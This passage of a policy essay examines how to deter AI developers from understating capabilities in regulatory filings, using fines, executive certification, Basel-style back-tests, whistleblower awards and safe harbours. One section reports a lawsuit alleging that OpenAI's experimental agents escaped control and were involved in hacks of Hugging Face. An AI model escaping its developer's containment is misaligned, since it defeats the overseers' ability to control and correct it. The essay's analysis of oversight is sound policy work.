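| New York, later violation | $3 million | $90,000 |
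| New York before the rewrite, later violation | $30 million | $900,000 |
| EU, for a developer with $50 billion in turnover | $1.5 billion | $45 million |
| Needed on the slope | $1 billion | $30 million |
| Needed at the cliff edge | $13.3 billion | $400 million |

Only the EU fine could deter the false report, and only on the slope. Even there, the Commission would have to impose two-thirds of its maximum fine to deter an understatement of three points. Article 101 requires it to consider proportionality and the gravity of the breach, and the Court of Justice can reduce the fine, so a developer will probably expect to pay much less. The Commission should also request the figures formally, because Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as requests for documents, and a provider might argue that the clause doesn't cover a false figure it volunteered.

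The low state fines are more reasonable than they look as long as little depends on the reports, because developers then have little reason to falsify them. The exception is a developer that fears another agency will act on its reports.

Detection is also weak. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California's law doesn't systematically verify compliance and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Outside groups can compare a company's published framework with its conduct, but they cannot check a confidential summary.

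SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, he used the state's older unfair competition and public nuisance laws (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

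The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $1,250 for each of about 275,000 misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, a total of $344 million, which an appeals court later cut to $302 million. Counting violations doesn't help when a company makes one false statement to one reader in a confidential filing. Bonta's other request, that OpenAI give up its profits from the practices, would work better there. A penalty based on what the company gained grows with the stakes, so the legislature doesn't have to guess the right maximum years in advance.

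### Volkswagen was caught late

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The pollution controls worked fully during a test but mostly didn't on the road. For years, regulators' laboratories took accurate measurements that didn't show how the cars ran in ordinary use.

Outsiders found the problem almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European governments that diesels could meet strict American limits. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who tested three cars on public roads with portable instruments. Their 2014 report found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Volkswagen blamed technical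 faults and recalled cars, but they still failed when California's regulator retested them. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed in January 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. With buybacks, repairs and lawsuits, the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion. American law already allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, but the risk of an enormous penalty didn't deter the company, presumably because those responsible thought detection was unlikely or expected to have left before it happened.

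Delay weakens a penalty even when detection is certain. To a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $1 billion fine seven years from now is equivalent to a fine of about $513 million today. The slope's $1 billion penalty would have to nearly double to make up for the delay. For voluntary reporting schemes, IAPS suggests a bond that developers would pay in advance and get back in stages for taking part in good faith. A compulsory version would put some of the money at risk from the first filing.

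The engineers needed only a car and a road for their tests, but nobody outside a developer can test its internal models. Outsiders can test a model once the developer releases it, so the law should make use of what they find then. It should also let the regulator vary its own tests. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency told all carmakers that it would add new road and laboratory tests but wouldn't say what they would be. An AI regulator could likewise publish most of its tests and keep a few secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

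### Make executives sign

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They certify that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement, and that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. Under section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, rising to $5 million and 20 years if the act was wilful.

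Personal penalties can be smaller than corporate ones because an executive receives only part of what the company saves by lying. A chief executive who owns 1% of a developer gains about $4 million if under-reporting saves the company $400 million. With a 3% chance of detection, a personal loss of about $133 million would deter the executive, compared with $13.3 billion for the company. Courts rarely fine individuals that much, but a wealthy executive may well regard prison and the end of a career as a loss of that size. A founder who owns 20% is much harder to deter.

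Prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. They first used the criminal provision against Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, which had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005 after his lawyers argued that the others had hidden the fraud from him.

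Studies disagree about whether certification makes reports more believable. In 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered executives at more than 900 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no reaction in share prices. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that banks' shares rose when their executives certified. Banks are harder for outsiders to understand than most companies, and AI developers are harder still, so the bank result may apply better to them.

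A draft of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required a yearly certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Lawmakers removed the threat of perjury before they passed the bill, which Governor Newsom later vetoed.

A new rule should ask for signatures from the chief executive and the head of research, since a finance chief can't judge who led an experiment. They should certify that the auditable figures match the logs and that the self-estimated figures are the ones managers use. They should also sign a list of every internal estimate that differs from the filing by more than five index points, which would make it hard for them to claim later that nobody told them about a higher estimate.

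### Make banks pay for forecasts that prove too low

The Basel rules penalise banks for bad forecasts, whether or not anyone lied. A supervisor compares a bank's forecasts of its one-in-a-hundred daily trading loss with the results over 250 trading days, roughly a year, and counts the exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the forecast. An accurate model should produce two or three. Under the rules introduced in 1996, the bank's capital requirement was a multiple of its average forecast, and the multiplier depended on the number of exceptions.

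| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

An honest bank with an accurate model still has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions. In the yellow zone, the bank may therefore try to show that it was unlucky. Ten or more exceptions would almost never happen by chance, so in the red zone the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong.

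The multipliers roughly cancel what a bank gains by understating its forecasts. Suppose an honest forecast would average $100 million, which gives a requirement of $300 million. If the bank instead reports 20% less, or $80 million, and its gains and losses follow a bell curve, it should have about eight exceptions. The multiplier then rises from 3 to 3.75, and 3.75 times $80 million is again $300 million.

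This removes the profit from shading but adds no punishment, and the bank keeps the saving while the exceptions accumulate. That may help explain why banks that were short of capital still under-reported their trading risk. The multiplier also stops at 4, so a bank that shades by 40% needs only $240 million. Supervisors have to respond to shading that large by withdrawing approval of the model. The current Basel standard starts from a lower multiplier, 1.5 instead of 3, and makes withdrawal automatic for any trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year.

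### A back-test for AI developers

AI developers could face a similar test whenever they release a model. In each quarterly filing, a developer would report its strongest internal model's scores on a set of named benchmarks. For each benchmark, it would also give a ceiling that it is 90% confident its next release will not exceed. If it reports a score of 60% in March with a ceiling of 68%, and outside testers score the model it releases in May at 75%, that result would count as an exception.

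With five tests and two releases a year, the regulator would have 20 comparisons after two years, and an honest developer should have about two exceptions. The zones might work like this:

| Exceptions in 20 comparisons | Zone | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Green | Back-checkers repeat the usual fifth of the evaluators' work |
| 4 to 6 | Yellow | They repeat two-fifths, and the developer explains each exception |
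| 7 or more | Red | Examiners' estimates replace the developer's own, at its expense, until its record improves |

If the comparisons were independent, an honest developer would leave the green zone about 13% of the time and reach the red zone about 0.2% of the time. A developer that set its ceilings low enough for 30% of results to beat them would leave the green zone 89% of the time and reach the red zone 39% of the time. But a strong model beats several ceilings at once, so honest developers would reach the red zone more often than these figures suggest. The regulator should therefore ask whether the exceptions came from one surprising release or from several.

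The regulator never has to prove intent, and an unlucky developer loses time and some control over its figures but pays no fine. Closer checks also raise the chance of detection, so a smaller fine is enough to deter a lie.

A developer can avoid exceptions by releasing weaker models or delaying releases, so the regulator should also test saved internal models. It should do this a few months after the filing that described them, when testers have learned to get more out of the models. The release test also doesn't show whether people or AI did the research. To check this, the regulator could ask the developer to forecast the share of compute that autonomous work will use next quarter, then compare the forecast with the logs.

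### When fear of fines floods the authority

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government and can face heavy fines for missing one, but a useless report costs them almost nothing. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators can pursue.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how fines for failing to report can lead banks to report too much. A bank sees how suspicious each transaction looks and decides which ones to report. The government can't investigate them all, so it relies on the bank to pick out the ones that matter. A moderate fine for failing to report makes the bank watch its customers and report the most suspicious transactions. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions that look less suspicious. Eventually it reports everything,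 and the government learns no more from the reports than it would from a full list of transactions. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging a fee for each report.

For AI, over-reporting is mainly a danger with notices of incidents and sudden capability gains. Suppose a regulator can investigate 20 notices a quarter. If developers file 25 and 10 of them matter, it will find about eight of the 10 even if it chooses at random. If a large fine for silence leads them to file 500, of which 12 matter, choosing at random will find about one every two quarters on average. A developer whose monitors flag 100,000 transcripts a week could easily file that many notices.

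A filing fee would do little to prevent unnecessary reports, because a fee low enough not to deter a worried developer from reporting would be trivial to a company that spends billions on compute. Precise triggers, such as a set rise in the compute share, should work better because a developer that knows exactly what it must report has less reason to file everything else. Each developer could also rank its notices by importance, and the regulator could treat a serious incident at the bottom of the list as a reporting failure.

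A quarterly form with fixed questions limits how much developers can report, but fear of penalties can still lead them to inflate their figures. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at six Canadian banks. Losses should have exceeded the banks' forecasts about 74 times, but did so only twice. Excess caution cost those banks capital, which gave them some reason to limit it. Under information-only reporting, a developer could give absurdly high ceilings without losing anything. The back-test should therefore also count ceilings that no release comes near, and the ban on false figures should cover overstatement as well as understatement.

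### What securities law adds, and where it stops

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its executives now have to certify its quarterly and annual reports under Sarbanes-Oxley. Investors can sue over materially false statements, whereas under the AI laws of California and New York only the attorney general can. Investors who bought shares issued under the registration statement, the document that accompanied the share sale, don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A false claim in that document about how much research AI does could cost the company far more than $1 million.

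The law covers only what matters to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and that courts weigh both the probability and the size of an uncertain event. The paper recommends that the SEC require prompt notices of material AI incidents and yearly reports on AI risks. It recommends this over rules based on what it calls abstract capabilities, because legislators, courts and investors already understand effects on customers and profits. But a sharp rise in research automation may not affect customers or profits until long after a government would want to know about it.

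Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related notices that listed companies filed for investors between November 2022 and September 2025, and almost all of them concerned commercial ventures. Lawsuits over misleading statements about AI rose from 7 in 2023 to 14 in 2024.

Most such suits allege exaggeration, because buyers lose money when the truth comes out and lowers the share price. Investors can also sue over an understatement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued because they had sold their shares at a low price after the company falsely denied that it was discussing a merger. But a company that stays silent is usually safe, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that leaving out information breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that never measures or mentions its research automation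 is therefore unlikely to be liable under that rule.

A lie in a confidential filing doesn't mislead investors either, because they never see it. Securities law helps the AI regulator only indirectly, by giving it certified public statements to compare with the confidential ones. If a developer's executives sign a statement telling investors that AI leads 40% of its research and a filing telling the regulator 26%, they need to explain the difference.

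This check will be weaker for larger companies. A capability gain that transforms Anthropic's prospects may be immaterial to Alphabet, Google's parent, which earns most of its money from advertising. A developer that remains private must not defraud its investors, but it files no regular public reports. An AI reporting law therefore needs its own definition of a material change, based on the size of the change in research rather than its effect on the share price.

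## Protect and reward employees who speak up

A developer can be fined for a false report only if someone discovers it. An auditor may need months to find an understatement that some of the developer's own researchers already know about. The law can make those researchers more willing to speak up by protecting them from retaliation, for example by letting them sue if the developer fires them. It can also pay them for information, usually with a share of the fine.

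In the running example, the regulator has a 3% chance of catching a developer that reports 49 when its true figure is 52, so deterring the lie at the cliff edge requires a $13.3 billion penalty. Suppose 40 employees know the true figure and each has a 1% chance of telling the regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 33%. This raises the total chance of detection to about 35%, so a penalty of about $1.1 billion is enough.

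Colleagues don't decide independently, because they share fears and have heard the same warnings from the company's lawyers. The company can also limit how many people know. If only five do, the chance that one speaks falls to about 5%. Confidential filings make speaking up even less likely, since researchers who know the index is 52 may never learn that the company reported 49. A rule should therefore require developers to show each filing to the staff whose work it describes.

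### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light, using lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They searched about 800 news articles per case for whoever had started the chain of events that exposed the fraud, and this was not always the person the press credited. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower.

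Employees uncovered 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The media and industry regulators uncovered 13% each. Employees have an advantage because they come across the evidence in their normal work, while most outsiders have to search for it.

Financial rewards also seem to encourage employees to speak up. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of a fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care and only 14% elsewhere, a gap that remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for other differences between industries. They found no evidence that the protection from retaliation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect.

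Protection may still help. Employees uncovered only about 37 of the frauds, too few to reveal a modest change, and the study could not include undiscovered frauds. But there is little evidence that protection alone will persuade employees to speak up.

### Does paying for tips reduce misreporting?

Since 2011, the SEC has run an award programme for people who volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. They receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, and the awards come from a fund financed by violators' penalties. In the year to September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

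Whistleblower awards are becoming harder to count on, and employees deciding whether to risk their careers will notice. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) puts the previous year's total at $255 million. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

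Many tips are also of little use. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. An AI regulator will probably find it easier to discard bad tips, because it oversees only a few companies and can check a claim about compute against the logs.

The number of tips doesn't show whether companies misreport less. Berger and Lee studied whether they do in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Their main difficulty was finding a comparison group, because the SEC programme created by the Dodd-Frank Act covered almost every listed company at once. But some states already had their own False Claims Acts, under which accounting fraud at a company could count as fraud against the state if the state's pension fund owned shares in it. Those companies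 had faced paid whistleblowers before 2011, so they could serve as the comparison group.

The study covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*. After the SEC programme began, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at newly exposed companies relative to the comparison group. The state laws had reduced it by about 11.5%. Their effect was larger where whistleblowers could gain more money.

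Berger and Lee could not observe fraud directly, so they used the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is to have misstated them. Some companies may therefore only have made their accounts look more ordinary. Berger and Lee also didn't assess all the programme's costs. But a second study found a similar effect, as the title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) indicates. Together, the two studies and the health care figures are fairly good evidence that paying whistleblowers deters some misreporting.

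Copying the SEC's formula would not work under current AI laws. California's largest fine is $1 million per violation, so the award would be at most $300,000 per violation, and a single fine would be too small to meet the SEC's minimum. But 10% of a $1 billion penalty is $100 million, far more than most people would need. An award linked to the fine also depends on whether the government collects it. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower identified key witnesses and saved SEC staff significant time, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money.

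A drafter could instead set awards by a published scale, from $500,000 for exposing a small understatement to $10 million for a large one. The levy that pays for outside evaluators could also fund the awards. The regulator would owe the award once it confirmed that the reported figure was wrong, whether or not it collected a fine.

### What happens to people who report

Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employees they could name alleged that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that this figure rests on only 17 people. Their study used more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 and tracked as many as 1,168 whistleblowers.

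Retaliation was common in this larger group too. More than a third of the employees said their company had fired them, and companies took no action against the employee in only 21% of cases. But among 89 people with profiles on a professional networking site, the average whistleblower found a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to one that was as good or better. In the long term, whistleblowers earned about 8.6%, or $6,500 a year, less than similar colleagues. The expected award of about $140,000 would cover that loss for 21 years.

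The income figures are rough, because Dey and colleagues used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. AI researchers also have more to lose than most of these employees did. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a researcher fired by one has few comparable employers to move to, and much of their pay may be in shares.

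### What the AI laws protect

Any employee of a developer may report a violation of California's SB 53, because the state's general whistleblower law covers violations of any law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Only the Act's "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a danger that breaks no law, and that danger must come from one of the catastrophic risks the Act defines. LawAI finds it unclear whether the covered employees include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team.

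The statute gives covered employees some strong rights, as AGORA's copy shows:

- A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent them from making a protected report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.
- A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.
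- If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

The last of these matters because motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies discriminating, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

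The Act's weakest points are its coverage and its penalty. It leaves out contractors, and the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue for damages. Earlier drafts covered every employee, contractor, board member and corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed most of these people from coverage, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage, saying broad protection could expose trade secrets and invite unfair use.

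The Act can protect covered employees before harm occurs, although the San Francisco Public Press says it does not. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a foreseeable catastrophic risk. It is harder to judge whether the harm could be large enough to meet the Act's definition of a catastrophe. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which covers contractors and has no comparable threshold.

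Congress has not yet enacted a federal equivalent. A bipartisan group led by Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A rival draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own version of these protections. Sayidali and colleagues still described all of these as proposals in August.

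Grassley's bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who faced retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, but the bill would not pay employees for information.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify two problems that matter for capability reports. The bill's danger clause refers to a "failure to appropriately respond", so a company could defeat a claim by pointing to almost any response. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, so an employee who exposed a false summary sent to California might get no federal protection.

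In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted online channel where people can report AI Act violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report these violations. Besides employees, the directive covers contractors, shareholders and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It doesn't require governments to pay rewards.

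### When an understatement breaks no law

An employee can know that a developer is hiding a capability gain without knowing of any crime or danger. For example, a manager might cancel a staff survey on AI use because last quarter's answers were embarrassingly high. No law requires the survey, and cancelling it hurts nobody. The table shows how the American rules would probably treat an employee who reported this or any of three other kinds of under-reporting.

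| What the employee reports | California's protection | Protection under the federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement about catastrophic risk in a summary for the state | Yes, for any employee | Only if it reveals a substantial danger or a breach of federal law |
| A public claim that AI leads 26% of research when records show 40% | Only if the claim breaks a law, for instance by misleading investors | Only if the claim breaks a federal law |
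| An accurate report of 26% that leaves out a less flattering 80% | Probably none | Probably none |
| A cancelled survey | Probably none | Probably none |

IFP notes that California's protections could apply to automated AI research if an employee reasonably believes that it creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. An employee who only thinks the government has an inaccurate figure would struggle to meet either condition. The EU directive comes closer to covering this employee, because its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating it. But the AI Act has no rule on reporting research automation, so cancelling a survey may not defeat the purpose of any of its rules.

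A law that required specific figures and records would close part of this gap, because many understatements would become violations. It could not close all of it, because a developer could still lawfully classify every doubtful task in the way that lowers the figure. The whistleblower clause should therefore cover under-reporting itself:

> A person may disclose information to a listed recipient if they reasonably believe it shows that a developer (a) reported a figure for its capabilities or research automation that its own evidence does not support, (b) left out a measure or record that would substantially change how a reader understood that figure, or (c) avoided, stopped or altered a measurement to influence what it would have to report. This protection applies whether or not the conduct breaks a law or creates a danger.

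The three parts cover false figures, flattering measures and decisions not to measure. The listed recipients should include the regulator, its resident examiners, the assigned evaluators, the attorney general, and anyone inside the company with authority to correct the report. A reasonable belief has to be enough to qualify for protection, because an analyst who supplies one input rarely sees the whole calculation.

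To some extent, this does turn every argument about methods into a protected disclosure, and developers will object to that. But a confidential complaint to an examiner who can check the logs places little burden on the company. The regulator should pay an award only if the complaint leads it to change the reported figure by a set amount, such as three index points. Protecting reports of lawful conduct also has precedent in federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect workers who report safety hazards that break no rule.

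The clause refers to "a person" because some of the best witnesses don't work for the developer. Gitau and colleagues point out that an outside evaluator may see that a company designed a test that would predictably understate a model's capability. The federal bill would probably not cover that evaluator, because they work for a separate organisation. Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. A developer's easiest way to retaliate would be to end access for the evaluator's whole organisation, which is another reason to let only the regulator end access.

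### Shares, secrecy agreements and trade secrets

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 53 protects salaries and benefits but doesn't mention the loss of shares. Gitau and colleagues add that courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares.

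Even a good chance of an award may not outweigh the risk of losing unvested shares. A researcher with $2 million in unvested shares and an even chance of losing them by speaking up faces an expected loss of $1 million, more than three times the largest award that California's fine could fund. The rule should prohibit developers from cancelling, delaying or buying back shares in retaliation, and require courts to count lost shares as lost pay.

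No law can stop the share price from falling when a scandal breaks. If it drops by 5%, an employee with $10 million in shares loses $500,000. Long-serving staff often know the most and also hold the most shares, so awards will influence them less. Contractors and outside evaluators are especially valuable witnesses because they usually own no shares in the developer.

Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when no court would enforce them, because few employees will risk a lawsuit to find out. Under the federal bill, a company could not enforce such an agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues recommend going further by adopting the SEC's approach, which forbids companies to impede reports. A regulator could then punish a company for the wording of its contracts without waiting for an employee to break one.

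Developers have a stronger case on trade secrets, because a researcher who hands over a compute log may also reveal how the company trains its next model. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it might not protect an analyst who reports a lawful understatement. A new rule should extend this immunity to every disclosure under the clause above, but limit it to material that the regulator needs. The date of a cancelled survey and the name of the file that contains the old results would usually be enough to show that a percentage is wrong, and nobody would need to copy a model's weights.

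### Would paid employees bypass the company?

Companies fear that awards lead employees to take evidence to the regulator instead of raising it internally, where the company could fix an honest mistake quickly. Dey and colleagues tested this with three appeals court decisions that increased whistleblowers' potential rewards in some parts of the United States but not others. Where potential rewards rose, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits, and the proportion who had first raised the matter inside the company did not fall.

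The extra lawsuits don't seem to have been frivolous. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases that ended in a settlement rose by about 3%. But the study couldn't include complaints that companies resolved before anyone sued, so it doesn't show how internal reporting changed overall.

Awards can also encourage employees to go to the company first. The SEC may increase an award for someone who used the internal system. If that person contacts the SEC within 120 days of the internal report, its rules treat the tip as if it had arrived on the day of that report. For quarterly AI filings, 30 days would be better, because a 120-day wait could run past the next filing. The regulator should also reduce awards for unreasonable delay, as the SEC did eight times in 2025. Otherwise, an employee might let a small understatement grow until it qualified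 for a larger award.

Employees should still be free to go straight to the regulator. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify people who use an anonymous internal channel, and only three or four people may know why a manager cancelled a survey. Resident examiners offer a safer way to speak up. If they interview 50 randomly chosen employees each quarter, along with anyone whose work they need to understand, a researcher can mention the cancelled survey in a routine conversation, and the company will struggle to work out who told the examiners.

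## Offer a safe harbour for candid disclosure

A company that discovers an error in its own reporting, such as a data centre left out of last quarter's filing, has to decide whether to tell the regulator. If the penalty is the same whether the company corrects the error or gets caught, its lawyers will probably recommend silence. A safe harbour changes that advice by reducing the penalty for a company that comes forward on stated terms.

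On the running example's slope, a developer that reported 49 by mistake and then found that its true index was 52 would, under the safe harbour, pay the $30 million of duties it had avoided, with interest, but not the extra charge for carelessness. It would end up no richer than if it had filed correctly.

### The EPA's nine conditions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a safe harbour since 1995. Its Audit Policy divides a civil penalty into two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the law, and the other, called the gravity-based part, reflects how serious the violation was. EPA waives all of the gravity-based part for a company that meets nine conditions.

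| Condition | EPA's terms |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system |
| Voluntary discovery | It did not find it through monitoring or auditing that the law already required |
| Prompt disclosure | It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law says so |
| Independent disclosure | It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation or heard of it from someone else |
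| Correction | It repaired the damage within 60 days of discovery, in most cases |
| Prevention | It took steps to stop the violation from happening again |
| No repeats | It had no closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, and no pattern across its sites in the past five |
| No excluded harms | The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or settlement |
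| Cooperation | It cooperated with EPA |

A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery still gets a 75% reduction in the gravity-based penalty. Suppose a plant saved $300,000 by running without a filter for 200 days, and the gravity-based penalty would be $2 million. (Maximum penalties can reach tens of thousands of dollars per violation per day, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA’s Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*.) The plant pays $2.3 million if EPA catches it. If it discloses the problem itself, it pays up to $800,000 if it found the problem by chance and up to $300,000 if it found it through an audit, which rewards companies for looking.

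EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that discloses a crime and meets the relevant conditions. A 2000 revision set the current terms and extended the disclosure deadline from 10 days to 21, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. Companies now have to file ordinary civil disclosures through an online portal, which processes them automatically.

The definition of discovery is the most useful part for AI. The 21 days begin when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has or may have occurred. A company can't delay the deadline by keeping the news from its lawyers or waiting until it is certain.

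Two of the conditions would work badly for AI. If developers must measure their research automation, most errors will surface during that required measurement, so the voluntary discovery condition would deny relief to almost everyone. The independent disclosure condition has a similar problem if examiners are on site all year, because a regulator can always argue that the examiners would probably have found the error. The test should instead be whether the developer came forward before it knew that anyone was asking about the figure.

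### Who comes forward, and with what

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to EPA between 1995 and 2020, according to agency figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication. In fewer than a dozen cases, EPA refused relief because of serious harm or danger. One of those cases involved a release that forced an evacuation, and another involved an employee's death. Refusals were probably rare because companies seldom disclosed anything serious, though EPA may have applied the exclusion leniently.

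*Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared the violations companies disclosed under the policy with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern reporting than emissions. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, EPA said in 2008 that many disclosures had been minor paperwork problems. The paper's comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because inspectors look for serious violations. It also can't show what companies did about serious problems they found but didn't disclose.

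This is less discouraging for AI than it sounds, because the rule is meant to prevent wrong reports. A corrected compute total is worth having even though it is paperwork. But developers may correct an index score from 49 to 50 and keep quiet when the true score is 60. A regulator can check for this by comparing the errors that developers volunteer with the errors that evaluators find. If the volunteered errors average one index point and the errors evaluators find average six, the safe harbour is attracting only trivial corrections.

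Companies mostly come forward when they expect to be caught. Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's point that leniency works only while the regulator keeps looking for violations.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators responded by moving enforcement resources away from them. But an earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with a more troubled history. The companies also chose to disclose, and some may have been about to clean up anyway, so the policy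 may not explain all of the improvement.

An AI regulator will have no long compliance records from which to identify the developers in the first group. It should therefore waive penalties for a developer that corrects its figures but keep inspecting that developer as often as before.

### Airlines have to stop the violation first

Besides protecting individual pilots who report to NASA, the FAA runs a disclosure programme for airlines. An airline that finds it has broken a safety rule can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA immediately, before the FAA learns of the violation another way. The violation must be inadvertent and not cast doubt on the airline's fitness to operate. The airline must also stop the violation at once and agree to a lasting fix. The FAA then closes the case with a letter.

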